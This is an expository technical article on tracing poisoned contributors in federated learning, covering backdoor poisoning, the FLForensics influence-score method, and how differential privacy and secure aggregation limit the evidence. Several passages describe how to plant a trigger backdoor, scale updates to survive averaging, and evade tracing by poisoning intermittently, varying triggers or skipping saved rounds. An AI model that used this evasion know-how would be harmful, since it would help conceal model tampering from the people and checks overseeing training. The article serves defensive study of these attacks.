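# Differential privacy and secure aggregation as obstacles to tracing poisoned training contributions

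## What does it take to trace a poisoned model to a contributor?

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together without sharing their data. Each party trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central party, which combines them and sends back the improved model. Companies use federated learning for credit-risk prediction and for next-word suggestions on keyboards. Because nobody can inspect anyone else's data, a dishonest participant can train the shared model to misbehave. Two techniques, differential privacy and secure aggregation, protect honest participants further by withholding information about individual participants. Tracing the damage to a participant requires the same sort of information.

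Suppose twenty hospitals want a model that sorts images of colon tissue into types such as tumour, muscle and normal lining, but none of them is allowed to share patient images. *TraceFL Flower Summit 2025* (2025), a presentation on a tracing tool, includes a similar task. The hospitals are the contributors (papers usually say "clients"), and a research institute is the coordinator ("server"), which combines their work.

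Training runs in rounds. At the start of round t, the coordinator sends out the current model's parameters, a long list of numbers written w_t. Hospital i trains the model on its own images and sends back only its update, g_t^(i), which is its new parameters minus w_t. The coordinator averages the updates, multiplies the average by a step size α_t and adds the result to w_t to get w_{t+1}, the starting point of the next round. For example, if one parameter is 0.50 and three hospitals finish at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.52, their updates are +0.06, −0.02 and +0.02. The average is +0.02, so with a step size of 1 the next round starts from 0.52. A real run does this for hundreds of thousands of parameters or far more, often over a thousand rounds. If the coordinator selects only some hospitals each round, it also has a participation record, which lists who took part in which round.

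Suppose one hospital, or somebody who has broken into its network, wants the model to call tumours normal on demand. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes a simple attack of this kind in an experiment with small drawings. Each malicious contributor picked a fifth of its training examples, all from among those that did not show a donut, turned a fixed pattern of 32 pixels in the bottom-right corner white, and changed the labels to "donut". It then followed the protocol exactly when training and reporting. Poisoning means supplying data or updates that will make the model misbehave. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, called the trigger. In the hospital case, the trigger might be a white speck in the corner of the slide and the false label might be "normal lining".

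A poisoner can also tamper with the update itself. Averaging over twenty hospitals divides each update by 20, so a hospital can cancel the division by multiplying its update by 20 before sending it.

Ordinary testing will probably miss this. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in an image classifier. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 83.1%, against 83.7% in a run without the attack, but it gave the attacker's label to 68.2% of images with the trigger. So the hospitals deploy their model, and some months later a pathologist notices an obvious tumour that the model has labelled normal. The image has a speck in the corner, and the model gives the right answer when the speck is removed. The consortium now has one bad input and twenty suspects. Tracing is the work of getting from that input to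 the culprit.

### What the two protections hide

Hospitals have reason to worry about their model updates as well as their images, because an update can reveal a good deal about the data used to compute it.

Differential privacy is a limit on how much one unit of data can change the outcome of training. Call the training procedure M, random noise included, and let D and D′ be two collections of data that differ in one unit. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

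Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller ε and δ mean a tighter limit. With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, an outcome that has a 10% probability without Hospital 7's data has a probability of at most about 27% with it; with ε = 0.1, the maximum is about 11%. The value of the guarantee depends on the privacy unit, which can be a single patient's record or everything one hospital supplies. Joint training usually enforces the limit in two steps. Clipping first shrinks any update longer than a fixed bound C to length C. Then the coordinator, or each contributor before sending, adds random noise in proportion to C. The inequality also applies to a poisoner's data, so when the unit is a whole hospital, it limits the evidence that the finished model can provide against the guilty one.

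Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the coordinator learn the exact sum of the updates but nothing more about any single update. In a simple version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each message then looks random on its own, but the random numbers cancel in the sum. In the example with three hospitals, the coordinator would learn that the total for that parameter was +0.06. It could not tell whether one hospital sent +0.06 and the others sent zero, or whether all three sent +0.02. Training works as before because averaging needs only the sum, but tracing a poisoned update becomes harder. *FedGT* (2025), a journal article on finding malicious contributors under this protocol, describes a "fundamental trade-off between privacy and security".

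How much tracing loses under either protection depends on how well it works when nothing is hidden.

### From poisoned records to poisoned updates

Tracing of this kind was first done on training data held in one place. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from a misclassified input and looks for the training records responsible. It takes the whole training set and groups the records by their effect on the model's parameters. It then uses an unlearning technique, which approximates the model without a given group, to find groups that the misclassification does not depend on. It discards those groups and repeats the process until only the records responsible remain. Across six types of attack, over 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned (precision), and it found 96.8% of the poisoned records (recall).

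Shan and colleagues work with groups of records because a backdoor needs a critical mass of poisoned records, and each one alone has too little effect to measure. When they tried influence functions, a standard estimate of what a single record does to a model, precision and recall stayed under 69% on a small image set. On the much larger ImageNet, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards. They also insisted on very high precision, since a false positive can lead to accusing an innocent contributor.

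None of this carries over directly to the hospitals, because the procedure needs all the training data and the consortium exists to avoid sharing it. The coordinator does have the hospitals' updates, and tracing methods for joint training typically assume that it kept them, as *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes in its review of the field. FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, is a good method to study because it uses everything a coordinator could store.

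A coordinator with all the updates could try to detect poisoned ones as they arrive. *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) inspects each update and reports catching over 96.88% of malicious ones on average while wrongly flagging fewer than 2.67% of honest ones, even where contributors' data differ. Jia and colleagues got worse results with other screening methods. Under one of their attacks, FLDetector, which looks for contributors whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, flagged all the honest contributors and cleared all the malicious ones on three of five data sets. Averaging rules designed to resist outliers did well on handwritten digits, where the most basic attack succeeded about 1% of the time or less. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, the same attack succeeded between 64% and 95% of the time. Screening is difficult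 partly because honest contributors differ. A children's hospital and a cancer centre will send quite different updates, and a rule that throws out unusual updates will throw out some honest ones too.

### The influence score

FLForensics needs a measure of how far each contributor pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Let x be the bad input, the tumour slide with the speck, and let y be the wrong label. The loss ℓ(x, y; w) is a number that is small when a model with parameters w confidently gives x the label y. As a backdoor takes hold, this loss falls. The fall over one round is approximately

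ℓ(x, y; w_t) − ℓ(x, y; w_{t+1}) ≈ −∇ℓ(x, y; w_t) · (w_{t+1} − w_t).

The gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the loss rises with each parameter, and the dot means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Adding this over all rounds gives the whole fall in the loss from the first model to the last. To share out the responsibility, Jia and colleagues replace the total change of each round by α_t g_t^(i), as if contributor i's update had been the only one, and sum over the rounds in which contributor i took part:

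s_i = −Σ α_t ∇ℓ(x, y; w_t) · g_t^(i).

This influence score, s_i, is positive when contributor i's updates moved the model, on balance, towards calling the tumour normal. It counts only each update's immediate effect. If a poisoned update in round 10 changes what the honest hospitals compute in round 11, the formula attributes that later effect to the honest hospitals.

A high score alone is weak evidence of poisoning, though. Suppose Hospital 12 runs a screening programme and nearly all its images show normal lining. Its honest updates push the model towards "normal lining" on every image, including the slide with the speck, so its score is also high. This is not rare in a consortium whose members see different patients.

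To fix this, the coordinator computes a second score s′_i with the same formula and label y, but with an input x′ that lacks the trigger. A picture of random pixels works as x′, which helps if the coordinator has no real images. Hospital 12 pushes every input towards "normal lining", including random pixels, so both its scores are high. The poisoner's push depends on the speck, which x′ lacks, so its s is high and its s′ is low. Honest hospitals with few normal slides score low on both.

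A toy example with invented numbers shows the separation. The model has two parameters. Raising the first makes "normal lining" more likely when the speck is present, and raising the second makes it more likely for any image. The gradient is (−0.8, −0.6) for the slide with the speck and (0, −1) for the random picture. Training lasts one round, with a step size of 1.

| Contributor | Update | s | s′ | s′/s |
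|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Screening hospital | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Cancer centre | (0, −1) | −0.6 | −1 | (not a suspect) |

On s alone the poisoner and the screening hospital look much alike. The ratio s′/s pulls them apart.

With many contributors, FLForensics first scales s and s′ to the same range and groups nearby pairs (s_i, s′_i) with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of groups in advance. Groups whose average s is positive are suspects. For each suspect group, the method divides the sum of s′ by the sum of s and flags the group if this ratio is no larger than the ratio for all suspect groups combined. It applies the same threshold individually to points that HDBSCAN assigns to no group. In the toy case, with each contributor standing for a group, the combined ratio is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The poisoner's ratio is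 below this threshold, and the screening hospital's is well above it.

Jia and colleagues also prove that malicious and honest scores fall in the order the method relies on, under two assumptions. The first is that the loss is linear near each w_t. The second, which they use as their definition of a poisoning attack, is that in every saved round a malicious update lowers the loss on the bad input at least as much as any honest update would, and lowers the loss on x′ no more than an honest one would. Because the second assumption is so close to the conclusion, support for the method comes mostly from the experiments.

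### How well it worked

The standard set-up had 100 contributors, 20 of them malicious, all taking part in every round. The five data sets were CIFAR-10, small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, similar pictures of clothing, tweets labelled positive or negative, and photographs of fruit. The fruit experiment had only 40 contributors, 8 of them malicious. To make the contributors' data differ, the experimenters gave half of the images with each label to one group of about a tenth of the contributors and spread the rest over the others. The tweets came from real users, so they did not need to be divided this way.

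Each data set was tested with three attacks. In the scaling attack, the poisoners train on copies of their own examples that carry the trigger and the false label, and may multiply the resulting update. The "A little is enough" attack uses the same data but computes the update by solving an optimisation problem. The edge attack has no trigger and mislabels unusual inputs, such as photographs of unripe bananas labelled "cucumber".

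FLForensics sorted every contributor correctly in eleven of these fifteen combinations and made few errors in the other four. On the tweets, it wrongly flagged two of the 80 honest contributors under the scaling attack and three under the edge attack. On CIFAR-10, it missed two of the 20 poisoners under the edge attack. On the fruit photographs, it wrongly flagged one honest contributor and missed one poisoner under the same attack.

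The method needs the second input. With s alone, it wrongly flagged ten of the 80 honest contributors on CIFAR-10 under the scaling attack. The sorting rule had given about ten contributors data rich in the target label, so the method seems to have flagged that whole group, although it also produced ten false flags on the tweets, which nobody had sorted. The older *Poison Forensics* procedure also flagged ten honest contributors in this CIFAR-10 test, even though Jia and colleagues had given it access to everyone's private data, which no real coordinator would have.

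Several variations in the set-up did little harm to tracing. It stayed perfect when the coordinator called on only 10% of contributors per round, although in that test the coordinator saved every round. With 40% of contributors malicious, the method missed two of the 40 and flagged no honest contributors. When the data differed more sharply between contributors than in the standard set-up, it missed three of 20 poisoners. It caught all the poisoners who altered their images but left the labels correct, but it also raised five false flags. The method cannot trace attacks that only make the model worse overall, because in those attacks the bad input is no different from any other.

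Tracing also helped repair the model. In the CIFAR-10 edge attack, retraining without the flagged contributors cut the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%, even though two poisoners remained.

The method needs little storage for models of this size. By default, the coordinator saved the model and all updates every tenth round, which for CIFAR-10 meant 150 saved rounds and 15.22 GB, or about a megabyte per update. Fifty saved rounds still gave perfect results, while ten led to three false flags. Storage grows in proportion to model size, so with a billion parameters at four bytes each, the same 150 rounds and 100 contributors would take about 60 terabytes (own arithmetic). The method also assumes that the coordinator has not been compromised, and Jia and colleagues concede that an intruder who breaks in after training would find a store of updates that otherwise need not exist.

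### Where tracing failed

Jia and colleagues tested five ways a poisoner who knows about FLForensics could try to evade it, using the scaling attack on CIFAR-10: poisoning only at fixed intervals, poisoning in random rounds, and changing the trigger's position, size or colour. The table shows some of the results, with their percentages converted to counts.

| Variation | Attack success | Poisoners missed (of 20) | Honest contributors flagged (of 80) |
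|---|---|---|---|
| Poison in every round | 68.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Every 5th round | 73.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Every 10th round | 11.6% | 0 | 10 |
| Each round with probability 0.5 | 54.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Each round with probability 0.2 | 20.0% | 7 | 1 |
| Trigger at random positions | 10.2% | 6 | 0 |
| White square, 3×3 pixels | 14.2% | 0 | 0 |
| White square, 2×2 pixels | 0.1% | 20 | 10 |
| Black trigger | 0.0% | 20 | 10 |

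They interpret this as a dilemma for the attacker, who can evade tracing only by giving up most of the backdoor's strength. The table mostly supports this. Tracing failed badly only when the backdoor worked a fifth of the time or less, and some weak backdoors, like the 3×3 square, were still easy to trace. But a backdoor that works on one slide in five would be a serious problem in a hospital, and at that strength tracing missed seven of the 20 culprits. The poisoners who flipped a coin each round kept most of the attack's strength, and tracing missed two of them.

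The five tests also leave out some evasions. A poisoner could add many ordinary examples of the target label to raise s′ and pass for a screening hospital, or could learn which rounds the coordinator saves and refrain from poisoning in those. The coordinator can guard against the second evasion by keeping the schedule secret or saving every round. The first looks harder to counter, and how much it would weaken the backdoor is an open question.

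In the last two rows, the backdoor did not work at all, but ten innocent contributors still came under suspicion. This follows from the flagging rule. The threshold is a weighted average of the suspect groups' own ratios, and the lowest value in a set can never exceed the average. So whenever there is a suspect group, the rule flags at least one, guilty or not. An investigator who traced an ordinary model mistake would still get names back. Jia and colleagues propose a check to run beforehand. If s and s′ are of similar size in every suspect group, the input is probably an ordinary mistake and the tracing should stop. The check correctly classified 48 of 50 backdoor inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary mistakes. Any consortium that used the method would want to make this check compulsory.

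Tracing may also be unreliable when there are few poisoners. No experiment had fewer than 10% malicious contributors, on the grounds that attacks by fewer do not work. That may be true when all updates have similar lengths, but the reasoning does not cover a lone hospital that multiplies its update by 20. HDBSCAN formed no group with fewer than seven members in these experiments, so a single poisoner could only have appeared as a point outside any group. If the only suspect group then consisted of honest hospitals with many examples of the target label, the rule would flag them, regardless of how it treated the ungrouped point. The published figures are encouraging, but they do not show that the method would work for a consortium of twenty with one malicious member.

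### Length, direction and noise

FLForensics scales every update to length 1 before computing any score, so only the update's direction counts. This matters a great deal for differential privacy. Jia and colleagues tested the method on poisoners who multiplied their updates by factors from 0.5 to 40, and it still identified them perfectly at every factor tested.

Clipping, the first step of differentially private training, can change an update's length but not its direction. It replaces an update g by g · min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the length of g and C is the maximum length allowed. Dividing the clipped update by its length gives g/‖g‖, which is what FLForensics would have computed from g without clipping. Clipping does change the course of training, because the coordinator averages shorter updates, and so it changes the models w_t at which FLForensics takes its gradients. But the direction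 of each contributor's update is still available, so clipping does not by itself defeat tracing. Noise can, because it changes the direction, and secure aggregation prevents the coordinator from seeing individual updates, so these two steps need examining.

To trace a backdoor in the way FLForensics does, a coordinator has to hold:

- the individual updates, from enough rounds for the poisoner's pushes to add up;
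- the intermediate models w_t from the same rounds, because the score uses the gradient at each of them;
- the participation record, which ties each update to a name and fixes the rounds that go into each contributor's sum;
- at least one input that is known to set off the backdoor, with the wrong label that the model gives it.

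## How much evidence against one contributor can a differentially private model carry?

Suppose the twenty hospitals trained their model with differential privacy, and the coordinator deleted each update after adding it in. When the pathologist finds the mislabelled tumour, an investigator has the released model, and perhaps the intermediate models w_1, w_2 and so on, but nothing that any one hospital sent. Suppose also that the privacy unit is a whole hospital, since a guarantee that covered only single patient records would constrain the investigator far less.

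She suspects Hospital 7 and has to decide whether it supplied honest data, making the full dataset D_0, or poisoned data, making it D_7. The other nineteen hospitals supply the same data in both cases. D_0 and D_7 differ in one unit, so the inequality that defines differential privacy applies to them in both directions.

### Why a cleverer analysis does not help

An investigator can do a great deal with a model. She can feed it slides with specks of different sizes, search for other triggers, retrain it or compare its parameters with those of other models. Let A stand for her whole procedure, which ends either in accusing Hospital 7 or in not accusing it. The procedure sorts all possible models into two sets. If S is the set of models that lead to an accusation, then "A accuses Hospital 7" and "training produced a model in S" are the same event, so

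Pr[A accuses, given D_7] = Pr[M(D_7) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D_0) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · Pr[A accuses, given D_0] + δ.

The definition holds for every set S, so it holds for this one, whatever A does. If A uses randomness, the inequality holds for each possible outcome of the random choices, and therefore for the average. Privacy researchers call this the post-processing property. Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, prove it for δ = 0. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, prove a more general version, in which further processing never gives an investigator a combination of error rates that the original output did not allow. More computing power or a better forensic method therefore cannot overcome the limit. Knowing every pixel of the other nineteen hospitals' images does not help her either, because the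 inequality holds for every fixed choice of their data.

The inequality also applies to a backdoor that identifies its author, and it limits the attack as well as the evidence. Suppose Hospital 7 trains the model to call a tumour normal whenever the slide carries a mark that only Hospital 7's scanner leaves. The inequality covers this case because "the finished model reacts to that mark" is an event. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, if poisoning produced such a model 60% of the time, honest training would have to produce one at least 22% of the time (own arithmetic). Honest training would almost never produce one, so a lone poisoner cannot do so often either.

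### How far the model can shift suspicion

We start with δ = 0. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed model if Hospital 7 poisoned its contribution, divided by its probability if Hospital 7 was honest. (Parameters are continuous, so strictly these are probability densities.) Applying the inequality to a very small set around the observed model shows that the ratio is at most e^ε. Swapping D_0 and D_7 shows that it is at least e^(−ε).

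By Bayes' rule, the investigator multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio. Suppose that before looking at the model she gave Hospital 7 a 10% chance of being guilty, or odds of 1 to 9. With ε = 1, the most incriminating model possible raises the odds to 2.72 to 9, which is a 23% chance. The model most favourable to the hospital lowers the chance to about 4% (own arithmetic). So under a tight limit, the model can't provide enough evidence to convict Hospital 7 or to clear it.

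In practice the investigator will not know the other hospitals' data and will have to average over its possible values. The limit on the ratio still holds if her beliefs about their data are the same under both accounts. Wasserman and Zhou's theorem on tests has this form. It assumes that the data is a random sample and that the investigator knows both the distribution it came from and exactly how the privacy mechanism works.

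When δ is above zero, some outcomes can break the limit on the ratio. In an extreme case, a training procedure could publish every update with probability δ and otherwise publish nothing. This satisfies the definition with ε = 0, but in the unlucky case the evidence is conclusive. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, show how to limit the probability of such exceptions. For any ε′ larger than ε, the ratio stays between e^(−ε′) and e^(ε′) except with probability at most

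δ′ = δ(1 + e^(−ε′)) / (1 − e^(ε−ε′)).

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and ε′ = 1.1, the probability that the ratio falls outside the range from about 0.33 to 3.0 is at most 0.014% (own arithmetic). For Gaussian noise, this upper bound is very conservative. When Sørensen and colleagues simulated how often their limits on an adversary's change of belief fail, failures were several orders of magnitude rarer than the theoretical maximum.

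### How often a test can catch the poisoner

An investigator who may one day have to defend an accusation needs a rule with a known false accusation rate. Write α, without a subscript, for the probability that the rule accuses Hospital 7 when it was honest. The inequality for A then becomes a limit on how often the rule catches Hospital 7 when it did poison:

detection probability ≤ e^ε · α + δ.

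Wasserman and Zhou prove this for δ = 0, and *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) states it with δ included. An investigator who ignored the model and accused Hospital 7 at random 1% of the time would accuse it 1% of the time whether it was innocent or guilty. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that a test without any information always has equal rates of false accusation and detection. The model therefore contributes only the amount by which the detection rate exceeds α.

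At α = 1% and δ = 0, the best possible test catches a poisoner at most 2.7% of the time when ε = 1, 7.4% when ε = 2 and 55% when ε = 4 (own arithmetic). At ε = 8 the formula gives 2,981%, which is no limit at all. Kairouz and colleagues show that differential privacy is equivalent to two inequalities of this type, and the other one still applies at large ε:

missed detection probability ≥ e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α).

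For α = 1%, the second inequality becomes the stricter of the two once ε passes about 4.6. At ε = 8, it guarantees only that the test will miss at least about one poisoner in 3,000, so the detection rate could still reach 99.97%.

These ceilings cannot be lowered for differential privacy in general, because some differentially private procedures reach them. For example, a procedure could publish a single word about Hospital 7, "poisoned" or "honest", that is correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 73% at ε = 1. An investigator who accuses in a fixed fraction of the cases where the word is "poisoned", and never otherwise, detects poisoning with probability exactly e^ε · α for small α. A trained model provides much less direct evidence, so a large ε permits successful tracing but does not make it likely.

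The investigator also has twenty suspects. If she applies the rule to each hospital at α = 1%, she has up to a 19% chance of accusing at least one of the nineteen innocent ones. She can bring that below 1% by using α = 0.05% for each hospital, but at ε = 4 this cuts her maximum chance of catching the culprit from 55% to 2.7% (own arithmetic).

### Which of the twenty did it?

Once the consortium is sure that the model has a backdoor, the investigator needs to know who planted it. Even without added noise, the shared model does not record who contributed what. *FedAttr* (2026) makes this point about watermarks, which are detectable signals hidden in training data. Finding a watermark in a jointly trained language model does not identify the contributor who used the watermarked data.

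Assume exactly one poisoner, and compare "Hospital 7 did it" with "Hospital 12 did it". Moving the blame changes two contributors, because Hospital 7's poisoned data become honest and Hospital 12's honest data become poisoned. Each change can alter the probability of the observed model by a factor of e^ε, so the likelihood ratio can reach e^(2ε). If all n hospitals were equally suspect to begin with, the probability of Hospital 7's guilt after seeing the model is 1 divided by (1 + the sum of the other hospitals' likelihoods relative to Hospital 7's). Each of those n − 1 relative likelihoods is at least e^(−2ε), which gives

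Pr[Hospital 7 did it, given the model] ≤ e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + n − 1).

*Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) derives the general form of this formula for any starting probability and any number of changes. With twenty hospitals, the starting probability is 5%, and the ceiling is 28% at ε = 1, 74% at ε = 2 and 95.5% at ε = 3 (own arithmetic).

These percentages apply to the most revealing model that training could produce, and such a model may be very rare. A different limit applies to how often the investigator is right across all the models training could produce, if she always names exactly one hospital. If all twenty hospitals were honest, the probabilities of her naming each one would add up to 1. Poisoning by a hospital can multiply the probability that she names it by at most e^ε. Her chance of being right, averaged over the twenty possible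 culprits, is therefore at most e^ε/20. This is 13.6% at ε = 1 and 37% at ε = 2, about half the ceilings above (own arithmetic). At ε = 3 the limit reaches 100% and is no longer useful.

The ratio can reach e^(2ε) only if the poison depends on who sent it. Suppose an intruder would have sent identical updates from whichever hospital it broke into, and the training procedure treats all hospitals alike. "Hospital 7 did it" and "Hospital 12 did it" then involve the same poison and the same eighteen honest hospitals, and differ only in whose honest contribution is missing. This is one change rather than two, so the ratio is at most e^ε, and the ceilings for twenty hospitals drop to 12.5%, 28% and 51% at ε = 1, 2 and 3 (own arithmetic). But a poisoner that mixes a few altered slides into its own archive leaves traces of that archive in its updates, so the higher ceilings apply.

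All these figures assume that two collections of data count as neighbours when replacing one contributor's data turns one collection into the other. Sørensen and colleagues call this bounded differential privacy. Unbounded differential privacy compares collections with and without one contributor, so turning an honest hospital into a poisoner takes two steps, a removal and an addition. An unbounded ε of 1 therefore allows a likelihood ratio of e^2 between "poisoned" and "honest", and of e^4 between Hospital 7 and Hospital 12. The ceiling for naming one hospital out of twenty is then 74% instead of 28%. A consortium has to know which kind of ε its software reports before using any of these formulas.

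### What Gaussian noise leaves behind

Joint training usually gets its privacy from Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, for which the best test can be calculated exactly. Dong and colleagues do this for single training records, and the same reasoning works for whole contributors.

In each round, the coordinator clips all updates to length C, adds them up and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to every parameter of the sum. All hospitals take part in every round, and the coordinator releases every intermediate model. From two successive models and the step size, the investigator can work out the noisy sum for that round. Let h be the update Hospital 7 would have sent if honest, and p the one it would have sent as a poisoner. Clipping limits both to length C, so they are at most 2C apart. Let σ = τ/(2C), the noise level relative to the largest change one hospital can make to the sum.

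In the most favourable case for the investigator, she knows p, h and the other nineteen updates, and only the noise is hidden from her. The best test then works as follows.

1. She subtracts h and the nineteen other updates from the noisy sum. If Hospital 7 was honest, only noise remains. If it poisoned, the remainder is noise plus (p − h).
2. She measures how far the remainder extends in the direction of p − h and divides by τ. The result is a number with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 if Hospital 7 was honest and at most 2C/τ = 1/σ if it poisoned.
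3. She adds up these numbers over T rounds and divides by √T. The means have added up to as much as T/σ, but independent noise grows only with √T. So the total has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 0 or at most μ = √T/σ.
4. She accuses Hospital 7 if the total is above a threshold that an honest hospital would exceed with probability α.

If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, then

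detection probability ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ).

No other test does better, because the likelihood ratio increases with the total in step 3, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma a threshold on that ratio is the best possible rule. This holds even though each round depends on the ones before, because the investigator has w_t, and honest hospitals compute the same updates from w_t whoever is guilty. Dong and colleagues prove the general rule that the signals of successive rounds combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

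With σ = 10 and α = 1%, the detection probability after one round is at most 1.3%, barely above the 1% that random guessing would achieve. It can reach about 9% after 100 rounds, when μ is 1, and 75% after 900 rounds, when μ is 3 (own arithmetic). To keep it at 9% over 900 rounds, the consortium would need three times as much noise in every round. Here σ measures noise relative to 2C. If the consortium measured it relative to C, the same amount of noise would give σ = 20.

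A real investigator would do worse than this, because she would not know the honest updates and the poisoned update would rarely be the exact opposite of the honest one. If the two were at right angles and both had length C, μ after 900 rounds would be 2.1 instead of 3, and the maximum detection probability would fall from 75% to 42% (own arithmetic). She could do no better with only the final model than with the whole series, because the series includes the final model.

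The single number μ describes this evidence much more accurately than a pair (ε, δ). Dong and colleagues give an exact conversion, in which a mechanism with signal strength μ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for every ε ≥ 0 with

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

The table applies it at δ = 0.00001 and α = 1%. The middle column gives the upper limit for any procedure with that ε and δ, and the last column gives the upper limit when the noise is Gaussian (my calculations).

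| ε | Any procedure | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 55% | 8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% |

So a run with ε = 8 can still make it hard to identify a poisoner, even though the general limit rules out almost nothing at that value. The general limit is loose because it uses only one pair of ε and δ, while each run satisfies a whole curve of such pairs. The run with 100 rounds and μ = 1 satisfies the definition with ε = 4.4 and δ = 0.00001, and this pair alone would allow a detection rate of about 80%. The same run also satisfies it with ε = 1.83 and δ = 0.03. No consortium would advertise a δ of 3%, but that pair limits detection to 6.2% + 3.0% = 9.2%, which is the exact answer. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026), a recent paper on image-generating models, also prefers μ because the classical pair gives only loose limits over many successive noisy steps.

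Other kinds of noise show a similar pattern when a consortium releases several models. Suppose it releases ten, each with ε = 0.316 and δ = 0. Adding the ten ε values gives ε = 3.16 and a detection ceiling of 24% at α = 1%. The true ceiling is 8.4% (own arithmetic), based on Kairouz and colleagues' exact result for the privacy left after repeated releases. Dong and colleagues show that such a series behaves almost like Gaussian noise with μ = 1.

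### Evidence from outside the model

Differential privacy limits what the released models can reveal, but not what investigators can learn from network logs, witnesses or the records of the company that supplied the slide with the speck. They can combine this evidence with the model's using Bayes' rule. Suppose a log shows a stranger connecting to Hospital 7's training server, and this is 50 times as likely if the poison came from Hospital 7 as if it came from any other hospital. If all twenty hospitals were equally suspect beforehand, the log alone raises the probability that the poison came from Hospital 7 from 5% to 72%. At ε = 1, the model can multiply or divide the odds of Hospital 7 against any other hospital by at most 7.4, so the final probability lies between 26% and 95% (own arithmetic). In this case the log is much stronger evidence than the model, so the investigation should start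 with the log.

The participation record is also outside evidence, and it can make the model more informative. Suppose the coordinator picks a random tenth of the hospitals in each of 900 rounds, with σ = 10. With the record, the investigator can test only the 90 or so rounds in which Hospital 7 took part, and detection can reach about 8% at α = 1%. Without it, she has to test all 900 rounds, most of which contain nothing from Hospital 7, and Dong and colleagues' approximation for hidden participation limits detection to about 2% (own arithmetic). Their guarantee for random selection depends on nobody learning who took part, so a consortium that keeps the record cannot count on that extra privacy against an investigator who can read it.

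The probabilities in the definition of differential privacy come from the noise, and a coordinator that generates the noise from a saved random seed can reproduce it. An investigator with the seed could subtract the noise from each round and recover the exact sum of that round's updates.

If the coordinator adds noise only to the sum, it receives each individual update without noise. If it saves those updates, no value of ε limits what an investigator could learn from its disk.

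## When does differential privacy leave the contributor traceable?

The limits on what a model can reveal about Hospital 7 apply only if the privacy unit is a whole hospital, and they are strict only if ε is small. They also cover only what the training procedure releases. A consortium can truthfully announce that it used differential privacy with ε = 1 and still leave Hospital 7 easy to trace if the privacy unit was smaller than a hospital or someone kept the hospital's updates.

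### One record or one hospital

Hospitals want to protect their patients, so a single patient's record is a natural unit of privacy. The standard method for record-level privacy is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which clips the gradient from each record and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Suppose the consortium gets a record-level guarantee, and Hospital 7 poisons k of its records.

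To see how far the guarantee stretches, we can change the records one at a time. Let p_j be the probability that training produces a model in some set S when the data include j poisoned records. Each step changes one record, so p_1 ≤ e^ε · p_0 + δ, and

p_2 ≤ e^ε · p_1 + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · p_0 + δ(1 + e^ε).

After k steps, the δ terms form a geometric series, and

p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p_0 + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

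This result is known as group privacy. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) state in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* that the ε for a group of k records is k times the ε for one record, and that δ grows much faster.

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false accusation rate α of 1%, the chance of detection is at most 2.7% for one poisoned record and 55% for four. At five records the formula gives more than 100%, and at thirteen the δ term alone does. With 1,000 poisoned records, the factor e^(kε) has 435 digits, so the guarantee places no useful limit on the evidence against the hospital (own arithmetic).

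The formula is loose for Gaussian noise, but an exact calculation reaches the same outcome with only a few more records. A Gaussian procedure with this ε and δ has a signal strength μ of about 0.27 for one record. Ten records can move the result ten times as far, which gives μ = 2.7 and a detection ceiling of 64%. With twenty records the ceiling is 99.9% (own arithmetic). A backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned records to work, and a hospital that plants one has probably contributed well over twenty. Record-level privacy won't prevent tracing in that case, though tracing may still fail for other reasons.

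The same issue arises with VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained on its own computers. The guarantee in *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. A long document fills several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. A document of 5,120 tokens that appeared seven times would fill at least 35 sequences, so its ε would be at least 70 instead of 2 (own arithmetic).

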